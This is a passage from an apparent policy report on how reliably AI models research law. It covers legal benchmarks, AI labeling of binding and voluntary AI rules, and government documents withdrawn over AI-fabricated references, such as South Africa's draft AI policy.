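*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models released between February and June 2026. The models could search the web and a database of court rulings for up to three hours per question. Practicing lawyers wrote the 413 questions on US law and listed the points each answer had to contain, about nine on average. An answer passed only if it covered every point and its sources were genuine.

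Claude Opus 4.8 passed on 42.9 percent of questions, GPT-5.5 on 40.0 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 38.5 percent. But Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85 percent of the available points, so its typical failure was a largely correct answer that left out something important. For example, a legislator could get an accurate account of a reporting duty without being told who is exempt from it.

The models had to compare jurisdictions in 48 of the questions. The 13 models' average pass rate on these was 21.5 percent, compared with 27.2 percent on the whole test. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance. But the comparisons belong to a larger group of 116 questions that involve combining or reconciling several legal sources. The pass rate for this group was 20.4 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for the other questions, and every model did worse on it.

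The benchmark covers only US law, so its comparisons don't involve foreign languages or different legal traditions. Comparing national AI laws would probably be harder in those respects, though some questions about AI laws are simpler than the problems these lawyers wrote. GPT-5.5 did much better on Virgolin and colleagues' questions about the EU AI Act, which required no more than five points each.

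Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell sharply without search, to 8.7 percent. But models that searched more weren't more reliable, so a long list of searches in a model's report is no reason to trust it. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 searches and other tool calls per question, compared with 29 for Claude Opus 4.8, and Kimi's pass rate was 15.5 percent.

Questions about whether a rule was still valid had a pass rate of 28.7 percent, close to the average. This is mildly reassuring about outdated law, but the lawyers had specified a date for the answer whenever the law might change. Policymakers would benefit from doing the same.

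Including a date in a question about past law may not be enough to get the right version. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on questions whose answers depended on which version of a statute applied. Web search helped in many cases, but it worked much better for recent law than for older law. An official who asks in December 2026 what the EU required in March could therefore receive the rules in force in December. The study recommends searching a collection that stores every version of a statute with its dates.

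### Asking a second model to check for outdated sources

Some systems have a second model review each answer before the user sees it. That model may also receive a record of which documents have replaced others. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested what happens when that record is incomplete. They used 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced, because the publisher's index gives reliable dates.

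When the models had a correct record of which standards had been replaced, they caught nearly every answer that cited an outdated one. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. The models could also see the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and new standards.

| Reviewing model | Outdated citations caught without a record (of 24) | Caught with the incomplete record (of 24) |
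|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

All four models did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Warning them that the record might have gaps restored most of the correct flags that Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude had lost, but the models also became more likely to flag standards that were still valid.

Internet standards are simpler than law, so the exact numbers may not apply to AI policy. Canada's bill would be a harder case in one respect, because it lapsed without a replacement, so there was no newer text to compare it with. The reviewer would have to rely on a record such as Parliament's page, whose status line still listed the bill as in committee in April 2025. The page also gave the date the session ended, but the reviewer would need to know that unfinished bills lapse when a session ends.

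## Telling binding law from voluntary frameworks, bills and lapsed proposals

A search system can find the right documents and still misdescribe the kind of rules they contain. Mathur and colleagues asked their AGORA system, which used the small model Mistral 7B, to compare Turkey's national AI strategy with the EU AI Act "in terms of risk-tiering". The answer began with the claim that both "employ a risk-tiering approach", but partway through came the statement that Turkey's strategy doesn't explicitly mention one. A policy researcher who specializes in Turkey and the EU spotted the contradiction.

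The AI Act sorts AI systems into four risk tiers: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. It bans systems in the first tier and requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements. Turkey's document is a strategy and has no such tiers. A legislator who read only the opening of the answer would think Turkey had built a system like the EU's.

The answer described Turkey's strategy, a policy document, as having the regulatory mechanisms of a statute, though it didn't call the strategy binding. The question may have encouraged this, because asking how two documents compare on risk tiers implies that both have them. Dahl and colleagues found that models often accept false assumptions of this kind.

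The expert reviewed only three answers, which is too few to show how often such errors happen. People also use these terms loosely. In another question, the team compared Turkey's strategy with "other national-level AI Acts", as if the strategy were an act. The expert suggested South Korea's AI Act, a national statute, as an example of an international standard.

### The same words in laws, bills and guidelines

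Mathur and colleagues attribute some of their system's mix-ups between countries to governments reusing each other's terminology. Shared terminology also makes it hard to tell whether a document is legally binding, because a statute, a bill and a voluntary guideline can all describe "high-risk" systems and state what developers "must" do.

The most detailed figures on this come from Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They looked for rules on general-purpose AI in 19 countries and the EU, leaving out the United States and China. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents, and recorded the wording of each provision separately from the legal force of the document:

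| Wording | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Recommendations ("should") | 181 |
| Requirements ("must"), including standing duties of public bodies | 121 |
| Prohibitions ("shall not") | 64 |
| Reporting duties | 9 |
| Permissions ("may") | 7 |

Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22 percent) were in binding law. The table includes 185 requirements and prohibitions, so someone who treated them all as binding would be wrong about at least 100.

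Some of the strictest wording is in bills. Bills in Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria all say that AI providers must assess the risks of their systems, but none had passed when the researchers stopped collecting documents on July 30, 2026. Two Chilean experts told the researchers they expected Chile's bill to go no further in its present form. A model that read only the text of these bills could easily list all four countries as already requiring risk assessments.

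Wording can also make a document look weaker than it is. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has issued guidance on AI to the financial institutions it licenses. Schwab and colleagues classify the guidance as soft law, but an expert reviewer told them that an institution that ignores it risks losing its license. Schwab and colleagues count 55 of the 181 recommendations as "enforceable soft law" because the issuing body has enforcement powers. Neither "binding" nor "voluntary" describes these recommendations well.

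### Why type and status need separate labels

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, has used a language model to label the legal type of every document in AGORA, an archive run by its collaborator, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The labels follow the usual distinction between hard law, which a court or authority can enforce, and soft law, which they can't. A third category, "other", covers company policies and hybrids such as regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

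The model labeled the vast majority of documents as hard law, but only 43 percent of those had become law. Another 46 percent were defunct, and the rest were still proposals. Someone who filtered the archive for hard law and assumed the results were in force would be wrong about most of them.

A dead bill doesn't meet the group's own definition of hard law, because no one has to obey it. The label seems to describe what a document is or would have become if it had passed. That can be useful to a researcher studying what legislators have tried, but someone who needs to know the current law also needs a label for status:

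| Type | Current | Pending, lapsed or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Statute or bill | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Kenya's AI bill; Canada's lapsed AI and Data Act |
| Policy or guidance | Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework | South Africa's draft AI policy, withdrawn in April 2026 |

Hard law dominates the MIT labels, while binding law makes up only 22 percent of Schwab and colleagues' provisions. The different treatment of bills also helps explain this gap, since Schwab and colleagues put bills in a non-binding category. The two projects cover different places as well, because most of AGORA is American and Schwab and colleagues' mapping leaves out the United States. They also use different units, with MIT counting documents and Schwab and colleagues counting provisions. Neither result is an estimate of how much of the world's AI policy is binding.

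The shares of enacted and defunct documents are somewhat uncertain, because a language model also assigned the status labels. AGORA separately records when documents were proposed and enacted, as it does for California's SB 53. Comparing the model's labels with these records would be an easy way to find its errors.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which uses a copy of AGORA from March 23, 2026, reports that a systematic validation study is still under way and that the team is relying on spot-checks to find misclassified documents in the meantime. It also warns that the model tends to credit documents with covering a risk when they only contain related language. Mistral made a similar mistake about Turkey's strategy.

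In one of the project's headline results, the pilot study listed "governance failure" first among the risks that AI policy documents cover most. According to a later note on the map, this finding isn't usable because the model didn't interpret the category well enough.

### What a test on six documents can show

In October 2025, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues published *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, which describes a pilot, their first attempt to label the archive. They compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label more than 950. CSET's summary of the pilot names the chosen model but doesn't report how closely its labels matched the reviewers', so the summary can't be used to estimate an error rate.

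The pilot may not have tested labels for legal force. CSET's summary lists risks, actors, industry sectors and "other AI-related concepts". Legislative status appears by name only in the description of the April 2026 update, CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), which covers more than 1,000 documents.

Even a perfect score on six documents would be weak evidence that a model can identify legal force, because each document has only one such label. A model that mislabels 39 percent of documents would still get all six right about one time in 20 (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). To rule out an error rate above 5 percent with the same confidence, the researchers would need the model to label about 59 documents without a mistake.

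Most of AGORA counts as hard law, so six documents picked at random might include no voluntary framework, and a model that always answered "hard law" could get a perfect score. Picking the best of five models on the same six documents also tends to overstate the winner's accuracy, because some of its lead may be luck.

A small pilot can still help catch unclear instructions and rule out a model that performs badly. It can provide more evidence about risk coverage because each document gets many risk labels, although labels from the same document aren't independent.

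A model's agreement with people is more informative when reported alongside people's agreement with each other. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, reports both for passages from company documents. On whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk, Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement) ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a human, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between two humans.

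The model and the humans then chose which of 24 risks each passage mentioned. The researchers measured the overlap between two reviewers' choices by dividing the number of risks both chose by the number that either chose. If two reviewers each pick three risks and have two in common, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The average overlap was 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and a human, and 0.48 to 0.64 between humans. The model's choices were therefore about as consistent with people's choices as those were with each other.

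A model that does well at one labeling task may not do as well at labeling legal force. Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the titles of US congressional bills into policy topics. Accuracy depended on the model, the instructions and how many titles it received at once, and adding more explanation sometimes lowered it. The models often put abortion bills under health, for example, while the official coding scheme puts them under civil rights. The researchers conclude that each labeling task needs its own validation. The label "hard law" is a similar case, because a model can't determine whether it includes dead bills unless the prompt defines it.

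### How the twenty-jurisdiction mapping checked its labels

Schwab and colleagues relied much more on people. They began with international inventories of AI policy, then looked for the official text of each document. Language models helped to produce 471 of the project's 587 records, which include 205 findings that a jurisdiction had no relevant provision. The procedure for those 471 records had several steps:

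1. Claude Opus (versions 4.6, 4.8 and 5.0) looked for relevant provisions in the official text and suggested a value for each field, such as who has the duty and what happens if they ignore it.
2. A researcher compared the record with the official text and confirmed or corrected every field.
3. For documents in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, which the team couldn't read well enough, Claude Opus and Mistral translated the text into English and back again. People reviewed any important differences.
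4. Two researchers had to check any record that carried a low-confidence flag. None still had such a flag when the paper appeared.
5. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction. The team interviewed experts on Canada, Chile and Japan and had written reviews for the rest.

This is a much stronger check than the MIT project's spot-checks, but the paper doesn't report how often Claude was wrong. The researchers corrected its suggestions field by field, so counting those corrections would have given error rates, including one for legal force. The mapping therefore shows that people working with a model can produce a detailed comparison, but not how accurate the model would have been alone.

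This procedure could still miss some errors. Checking a suggested record won't reveal a provision that Claude failed to suggest, and reviewers may accept a plausible suggestion that they wouldn't have reached themselves. A second researcher could test for both problems by coding a sample of documents without seeing Claude's suggestions.

The paper itself is inconsistent about the legal force of Resolution 615 of Brazil's National Council of Justice, which governs the use of AI in the country's courts. Its text treats the resolution as hard law, but its reference list labels it "soft law". The resolution matters to the results because it contains one of only three provisions in the mapping that set both a deadline for reporting incidents and a consequence for missing it.

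The resolution appears to account for ten of the 85 binding provisions, so if it were soft law, the main figure, the binding share, would fall only from 22 to about 20 percent. But a legislator asking whether Brazilian courts must report AI incidents would get the opposite answer.

### Why many "binding" labels could be wrong

A model can be accurate overall and still be unreliable when it labels a provision binding, because most provisions aren't binding. Suppose a model labels 1,000 provisions, of which 220 are binding, the same share as in the mapping. It recognizes 95 percent of the binding provisions and mislabels 10 percent of the others as binding. These two rates are only illustrative, because no study has measured them for this task.

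| | Labeled "binding" | Labeled "not binding" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding provisions | 209 | 11 | 220 |
| Other provisions | 78 | 702 | 780 |
| Total | 287 | 713 | 1,000 |

The model gets 911 of the 1,000 labels right (91 percent), but 78 of its 287 "binding" labels (27 percent) are wrong.

The problem gets worse when binding rules are rarer. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing and evaluating AI, of which only six were in binding law. With the same assumed error rates, about 70 percent of the "binding" labels on such provisions would be wrong.

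Developers should pay particular attention to how often their tools mistake bills and guidelines for law. Finding more of the binding provisions would hardly make the "binding" labels more reliable. If the model in the table recognized all 220, 26 percent of its "binding" labels would still be wrong. If it instead mislabeled only 2 percent of the other provisions as binding, the figure would fall to 7 percent.

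A person could remove the 78 false labels by checking the 287 provisions that the model called binding. They would also have to check the other 713 to find the 11 binding provisions that the model missed.

Legal force depends mostly on the document, so a model that mistakes a guideline for a statute will probably mislabel every provision in it. Instead of checking all 382 provisions in the mapping separately, a person could establish the type and status of its 101 documents and apply those labels to the provisions inside. Some provisions would still need a closer look, since a binding statute can also contain recommendations or duties that don't apply yet.

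### Japan's AI law and the mapping that leaves it out

Japan has an AI statute, the AI Promotion Act. AgentScout's *AI Regulation & Policy Tracker* (2026) lists it as fully in effect since September 2025, with "no fines, bans, or mandates". But Schwab and colleagues report "no hard law at all" for Japan among the documents they mapped.

The mapping's scope probably explains this. A document qualifies only if it defines general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or addresses risks specific to such systems, so a law about AI in general doesn't qualify. The paper never mentions the AI Promotion Act, so this explanation is an inference from its rules, but it would make both statements correct.

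A model could easily miss that context. If a search returned only the passage about Japan having no hard law, a legislator might get the answer that Japan has no AI statute, which matches the passage but is false. A model that relied on the word "Act" could produce the opposite error, that Japan regulates AI companies much as the EU does.

The Act is hard to label as well as hard to find. Schwab and colleagues classify documents by their formal legal status, so they would presumably count it as hard law if it were in scope. The MIT group's definition requires obligations that a court or authority can enforce, and a statute with no fines or mandates may not meet it. The two projects could therefore label the same law differently, and a model tested against either project's labels could lose marks for a defensible answer.

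Japan's guidelines can have more practical effect than their legal form suggests. In June 2026 the government issued a new version of its guideline on buying and using generative AI. It requires suppliers to complete check sheets and to test their systems before release and after major updates. The guideline creates no legally enforceable duty, but a company that wants to sell to the government has little choice but to comply. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

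Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't have learned this from the documents alone. A language model that reads only official texts has the same limitation. An official with a question about practice in Japan would do better to ask a Japanese lawyer.

### South Korea's binding law and voluntary reporting rule

South Korea's AI Basic Act is easier to classify because it is a statute in force that imposes binding duties on AI companies, with a decree that fills in the details. But the legislator asking which countries require incident reporting could still get a wrong answer about South Korea.

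According to Schwab and colleagues, neither the Act nor the decree creates a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The reporting rule they found is in separate, voluntary guidelines for the financial sector. Under these guidelines, financial companies should immediately tell their supervisor about AI incidents that could threaten the wider system, but there is no penalty for failing to report.

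A model could read both documents correctly and still merge them into a false statement, such as "South Korea's binding AI law requires companies to report incidents immediately". Even Schwab and colleagues write that the guidelines "require" companies to report, before explaining that the guidelines are voluntary. The legal position may have changed since their paper appeared in August 2026, when the government was consulting on a further rule for developers of the most powerful models.

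Another source of confusion is which models each law covers. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the developer can contest this. South Korea's threshold for its most advanced category is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and a model must also meet conditions on how advanced it is and how severe its risks are. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would normally face the EU's extra duties but fall outside the Korean category. A table that marked both laws as "binding" would be correct but would not show this difference.

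### Voluntary documents that affect legal duties

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the duties it covers are legally binding. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they sign the code. Signing gives them one way to show that they comply.

Schwab and colleagues point out that the code's legal effect is limited. Unlike an official technical standard, the code can't give a company that follows it a legal presumption of compliance with the Act. No such standard existed for general-purpose models when they wrote. The Digital Omnibus also removed the European Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU.

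A model can therefore present a voluntary document as law, as in "The EU requires AI companies to follow its code of practice." It can also present binding law as voluntary, as in "The EU's rules for general-purpose AI are voluntary."

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets no fixed deadline for reporting serious incidents, but the EU's voluntary code of practice has a schedule of deadlines. A model searching for the EU's deadline could find one in the code and present it as law. Because the code is a genuine EU document, a quick check of the source might not catch the error.

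The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary too, but some statutes refer to it. For example, Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, as passed in 2025, lets a company avoid liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar recognized framework.

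NIST's framework is voluntary in Texas but has some legal effect there. A useful entry in a comparison would name the statute that refers to the framework and explain what a company gains by following it.

Other documents classed as voluntary are compulsory for particular groups. New South Wales in Australia has an AI assessment framework that Schwab and colleagues class as soft law, but a government circular makes it mandatory for the state's own agencies. A comparison should therefore record who has to follow each document, as well as its type and status.

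### How to measure the confusion

None of the tests described so far measures how often models present voluntary frameworks as binding law, or binding law as voluntary. The legal benchmarks mostly use statutes or court decisions, so models have few chances to make this mistake. The evidence for it comes from individual cases, such as the answer about Turkey, and from labeling projects without published error rates.

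Schwab and colleagues have published much of the data needed for a direct test, including the type and status of all 101 documents in their mapping, about 20 of which are hard law. Researchers could ask a model for each document's type and status, first giving only the name and then the full text, to separate recall from the ability to classify a document by reading it. Lawyers from each jurisdiction would first need to check the published classifications, since the paper is inconsistent about the Brazilian resolution.

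The score should count the two kinds of mistake separately, because a single accuracy figure would hide them. A model that labeled every document non-binding would be right about 80 percent of the time on this collection. The test should cover individual duties as well as whole documents. A model could correctly label South Korea's AI Basic Act as binding and the country's financial guidelines as voluntary, and still wrongly attribute the reporting rule to the Act.

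## Official documents published with AI errors

Several governments have published documents with errors that probably came from language models. In the best-known case, South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, 16 days after publishing it, because at least six sources in its reference list did not exist.

### The references in South Africa's draft

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies started work on an AI policy in 2024. Cabinet approved the draft at sittings on March 25 and April 1, 2026, and the department published it on April 10, with comments due by June 10, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The draft, which had no legal force, proposed an AI ethics board, an AI safety institute and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI.

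Reporters then looked up the document's 67 references. News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) gives five examples of false references. One cites an "AI Policy Journal" that doesn't seem to exist. The other four name real journals, but the articles don't appear in them. Editors at two of those journals confirmed they had never published the articles attributed to them, and the editor of a third couldn't find the article attributed to it.

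News24 concluded that at least six of the 67 references (9 percent) were made up but couldn't determine the exact number. Some of the 67 were submissions to a government inquiry or other documents that weren't presented as journal articles, so the share of false references among the supposed articles was higher.

Article One, a South African public benefit organization, found the problem independently. It wrote to the minister on April 24 about at least six fictitious sources, as MyBroadband reported.

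The department first said it was looking into "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the substance of the policy. But on April 26, the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft in a statement reproduced in Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*. He described the failure as "not a mere technical issue" and said unverified AI-generated citations were the most plausible explanation.

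### How the references got in

A month later, on May 26, the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told a parliamentary hearing that two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. The officials hadn't disclosed this while drafting. Reports of the hearing don't include the version of ChatGPT they used.

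Editing alone doesn't explain where the references came from. Jordan-Dyani traced them to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. But when the committee's chair asked whether the fictitious references had come into the South African policy from that document, Jordan-Dyani didn't confirm it and pointed to the continuing investigation.

The Chilean explanation fits poorly with News24's examples. Four of the five false titles mention South Africa and the fifth is about Africa, so a Chilean document would be unlikely to cite any of them. A model may have adapted Chilean references to suit a South African paper, as Claude 2 apparently turned an English case about easyJet into an Australian one about Jetstar in the test by the law firm Allens. ChatGPT may also have added new references during the editing. Comparing the two documents' reference lists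 would help to establish where the false references came from.

The errors probably went unnoticed because nobody checked every reference. Malatsi told the committee that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference", according to the South African technology site ITWeb. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that in September the minister added that the ministry had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft onwards. Both statements can be true, because people can argue about a policy's content for months without looking up its sources.

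### What has happened since

The department suspended the two officials on April 30, and some MPs worried that the two would become scapegoats for a wider failure. Malatsi appointed an unpaid panel of seven experts to review the policy's positions and evidence, but the department will still write the text. Cabinet approved the withdrawal in early June. A notice in the Government Gazette made it official on June 12, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

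The replacement draft is running late. In May the department planned to publish it for comment in January 2027. By October it was aiming to get the draft to Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). In late November, the officials working on the draft told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief MPs (Whitehead, 2026, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*).

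If the March target holds, South Africans will have waited at least about 11 months for a new draft. The scandal over the false references therefore delayed the policy, but there is no evidence that the references changed what it proposed. The law firm Fasken expected the overall direction to stay much the same, because the 2024 framework on which the department based the draft still stands.

### Whether anyone checked its account of foreign rules

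South Africa's draft AI policy drew on the EU AI Act, UNESCO's principles and a recommendation from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The law firm criticized the draft for, among other things, not defining "AI professional" and not explaining who would pay for the compensation fund. But it did not say that the draft misdescribed any of the three texts.

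None of the reports on the case mentions a systematic check of what the draft said about other jurisdictions. News24 tested whether the references existed, not whether the policy's statements were correct.

According to The Citizen, Malatsi told the committee that much of the draft's substance had gone unchallenged before the false references were discovered. This is weak evidence that the substance was sound, because the public had had only 16 days to read the draft.

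The Chilean document is another reason to check a draft's statements about other countries against the original texts. Officials translated a foreign text and used it as background for a national policy, which is a form of comparative research. If they or a tool they used had mistranslated a provision, the mistake could have entered the draft without being detectable from the reference list. The expert panel's work includes considering international approaches, so it could make these checks on the new draft.

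### A reference list added afterwards

A second South African department found a similar problem within days. On April 30, the Department of Home Affairs announced that it was suspending two senior officials over apparent AI hallucinations in its white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees (Moyo, 2026, *Home Affairs officials suspended over AI ‘hallucinations’*). Cabinet had approved this white paper as final, whereas the AI policy was only a draft for comment.

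Home Affairs withdrew the reference list but kept the paper. It said someone seemed to have generated the list and attached it after the paper was written, since the text didn't cite any of the references. If so, the false sources couldn't have shaped the policy, though they would still have misled readers about the research behind it. But the department was judging its own document and had good reason to prefer an explanation that left the policy intact.

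The department also hired a law firm to review every policy document it had produced since November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The US ruling on teen pregnancy grants

In a US case, faulty citations supported a requirement for grant recipients. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued new funding notices for its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program that required every recipient to teach "body literacy", an approach meant to help young people understand how a healthy body functions. The notices cited seven studies on the subject.

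Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex education group sued. One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up each citation and found faults in five, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), which quotes the court's opinion:

- Two articles didn't exist in any journal.
- Three named real authors but the wrong journals. The authors had published work with similar titles elsewhere, and it didn't support the claims. For example, HHS cited a study of infection rates among adults with several partners in support of a claim about adolescents' decisions.

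The plaintiffs didn't challenge the other two citations, which doesn't necessarily mean that they were sound.

On August 19, 2026, Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the HHS notices cited studies that appeared not to exist or not to support the claims, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". His inference from the pattern of errors is reasonable, but it doesn't establish which AI tool HHS staff used, or whether they used one. People also attach real authors to the wrong journal, though they rarely invent whole articles.

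The chatbot's mistakes may not explain the policy, which also appears to conflict with the program's own rules. By law, three-quarters of the program's money must go to copying approaches "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". HHS made body literacy compulsory for those grants too, while acknowledging in its notice a "near absence" of education standards on the subject. Even seven genuine citations might not have met the law's requirement.

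Crosscheck argues that HHS needed evidence that didn't exist and that the citations took its place. If so, officials chose the policy first and looked for support afterwards. The timing of the drafts and any chatbot conversations would show whether this is right. At the start of September the case was still open, and HHS had not appealed.

### Earlier cases, and who answers for them

South Africa was the first government to withdraw a document over AI hallucinations, according to a Rest of World article republished by Scroll.in. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had already published reports with similar errors in 2025. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* describes how outside researchers found references in them that were AI-generated or otherwise wrong, including 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 in one report. ENISA later issued a revised version that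 corrected some of the links.

The ENISA figure of about 5 percent isn't comparable with the 9 percent in South Africa. ENISA's figure covers incorrect footnotes, which can result from a mistyped web address or a page that has since moved, whereas News24 counted only sources that had never existed. CISAC, a security research center at Stanford University, also lists a White House health report among official documents that relied partly on nonexistent research.

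When a consultancy writes the document, it may be harder to hold anyone responsible. In the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, the news site The Independent investigated Deloitte's use of AI in a $1.6 million government report. A watchdog has since said that it can't investigate the company (Brake, 2026, *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*). Internal emails also showed that Deloitte had helped the government write its response to The Independent's findings.

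### Invented law in official rulings

The false references in these policy papers were mostly to research, not law. Two South African cases from 2026 involve invented law, but they concern rulings in individual disputes.

The more serious case began when six former Post Office employees claimed unfair dismissal. The Post Office was in business rescue, a process that protects a struggling company from many legal claims. In August, a commissioner at the state body that handles labor disputes ruled that the claims could go ahead, relying on a court judgment that didn't exist. Broughton (2026) reported in *South Africa* that the Labour Court called the ruling a "nullity" because business rescue barred the proceedings. The acting judge wrote that the commissioner appeared to have relied on AI without checking it.

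In this case the commissioner reached the wrong legal conclusion and cited a fabricated judgment for it. Of all these cases, this one comes closest to showing that invented law affected an official decision, but it does not prove that it did. The commissioner may have believed the invented judgment, or may have reached the conclusion first and then asked a chatbot for a judgment to support it.

The other case is less certain. In July the Labour Court paused a disciplinary hearing against three employees of Matjhabeng municipality until a separate review of two rulings by the hearing's chairperson. The court had found initial evidence that the chairperson might have relied on AI-generated authorities in those rulings, according to *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts* (Moyo, 2026). Some of the disputed authorities may be real but inaccurately cited, and the court had not made a final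 finding.

The best-documented cases compare as follows:

| Document and stage | What was false | Evidence of AI use | Who found the error | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy, open for comment | At least 6 of 67 references | Officials admitted editing with ChatGPT | News24 and Article One | Minister withdrew the draft |
| South Africa's immigration white paper, approved by Cabinet | Entries in the reference list | The department's inference | Not reported | Department withdrew the list but kept the paper |
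| HHS funding notices, issued to applicants | 5 of 7 citations on body literacy | The judge's inference | A lawyer for the plaintiffs | Judge criticized the citations; case still open in September |
| ENISA threat report, published | 26 of 492 footnotes | Outside researchers' inference | Outside researchers | ENISA corrected some links |
| Post Office labor ruling, issued | A court judgment | The judge's inference | Identified in court | Court declared the ruling a nullity |

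Only one row includes an admission of AI use, and it covers only editing. In the other rows, the main evidence of AI use is that the errors resemble those a language model makes.

### No reported case of misdescribed foreign law

None of the reports on these cases describes a government or parliamentary paper that misstated another country's law because of AI. The invented judgment in the Post Office case was presented as domestic law, and the false references in the other documents were mostly to academic research.

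This doesn't show that such errors are rare, because a misread law is much harder to spot than an invented source. Policy papers don't always cite a source for what they say about foreign law, so a reader may have nothing obvious to look up.

Proving that AI caused the mistake would be even harder. An invented article is strong evidence of a language model, because people seldom make one up by accident. But people often misread foreign statutes. The taxonomy by Alanoca and colleagues cited article numbers from outdated drafts of the EU AI Act, with no sign that AI was to blame. The same mistake in a government paper would look like ordinary carelessness, even if a chatbot had made it.

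If readers notice some kinds of AI error more often than others, the public record could greatly distort how common each kind appears. Suppose officials draft 1,000 papers with AI, of which 20 contain an invented reference and 100 contain a misreading of a foreign law. If readers notice half of the invented references but only 2 percent of the misreadings, the public will hear about ten invented references and two misreadings, even though misreadings were five times as common.

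These numbers are hypothetical, but the real imbalance could be even larger. In the Colombian study, models cited real provisions that didn't support their claims about 28 times as often as they cited provisions that didn't exist. To find the less obvious kind of error in the HHS case, Talmor had to track down the real articles and read them, which is a lot of work for someone who has no lawsuit to prepare.

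### Why the cases can't give an error rate

These cases show that false references can get through several layers of government review. South Africa's Cabinet approved both the AI policy and the immigration paper, and neither department reported catching the false references before publication.

These cases can't show how often AI fails, because no one knows how many official documents were written with it. Officials don't always disclose using AI, and no one counts the documents written with it that contain no AI errors. Five cases would be alarming if governments had used AI in only 50 documents, but much less so if they had used it in 50,000.

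The documents people check are also unusual. An AI policy with AI-generated references makes a good news story, and the plaintiffs in the HHS case had a legal reason to examine every footnote. The Home Affairs announcement came four days after Malatsi withdrew the AI policy, perhaps because the first scandal prompted people to look at other papers. A run of cases can therefore reflect more checking rather than more errors. The same kind of mistake might go unnoticed for years in a routine report on a less newsworthy subject.

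Staff at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, checked 203 asylum interview summaries produced by an AI tool, and 45 failed, according to Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. Open Rights Group, a campaign organization that obtained internal documents, says the tool is built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The failure rate was 22 percent. If staff chose the summaries at random, the true rate was probably between 17 and 28 percent. These are internal summaries of interviews, not published accounts of law, so the rate does not measure errors in policy papers. But a government can measure errors in its own AI-assisted work this way, by checking a sample without waiting for complaints.

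Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* criticizes the Home Office for having experts check only 0.3 percent of the summaries generated between April and July. This is a serious complaint for the people whose summaries nobody checked. But a small random sample can work well for estimating the error rate. How the sample is chosen and what counts as a failure matter more than the percentage checked.

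The same approach would work for policy papers. Researchers could randomly select 300 official documents that discuss other countries' laws and ask lawyers from those countries to check every statement about their laws. If none of the documents had a serious error, the true share with such errors would probably be below 1 percent. The sample should include papers from before November 2022, because officials misread foreign law long before chatbots existed. Only an increase since then would point to AI.

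South Africa's Home Affairs review covers all of the department's policy documents since ChatGPT's release, including those that nobody had complained about. It could show what share of them contain false references, provided that both the number of documents checked and the number with errors are published. Unless the law firm also compares the documents with the laws they describe, the review will miss the errors that matter most in a comparison of countries.

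## How an error in a brief could reach a statute, and which checks could stop it

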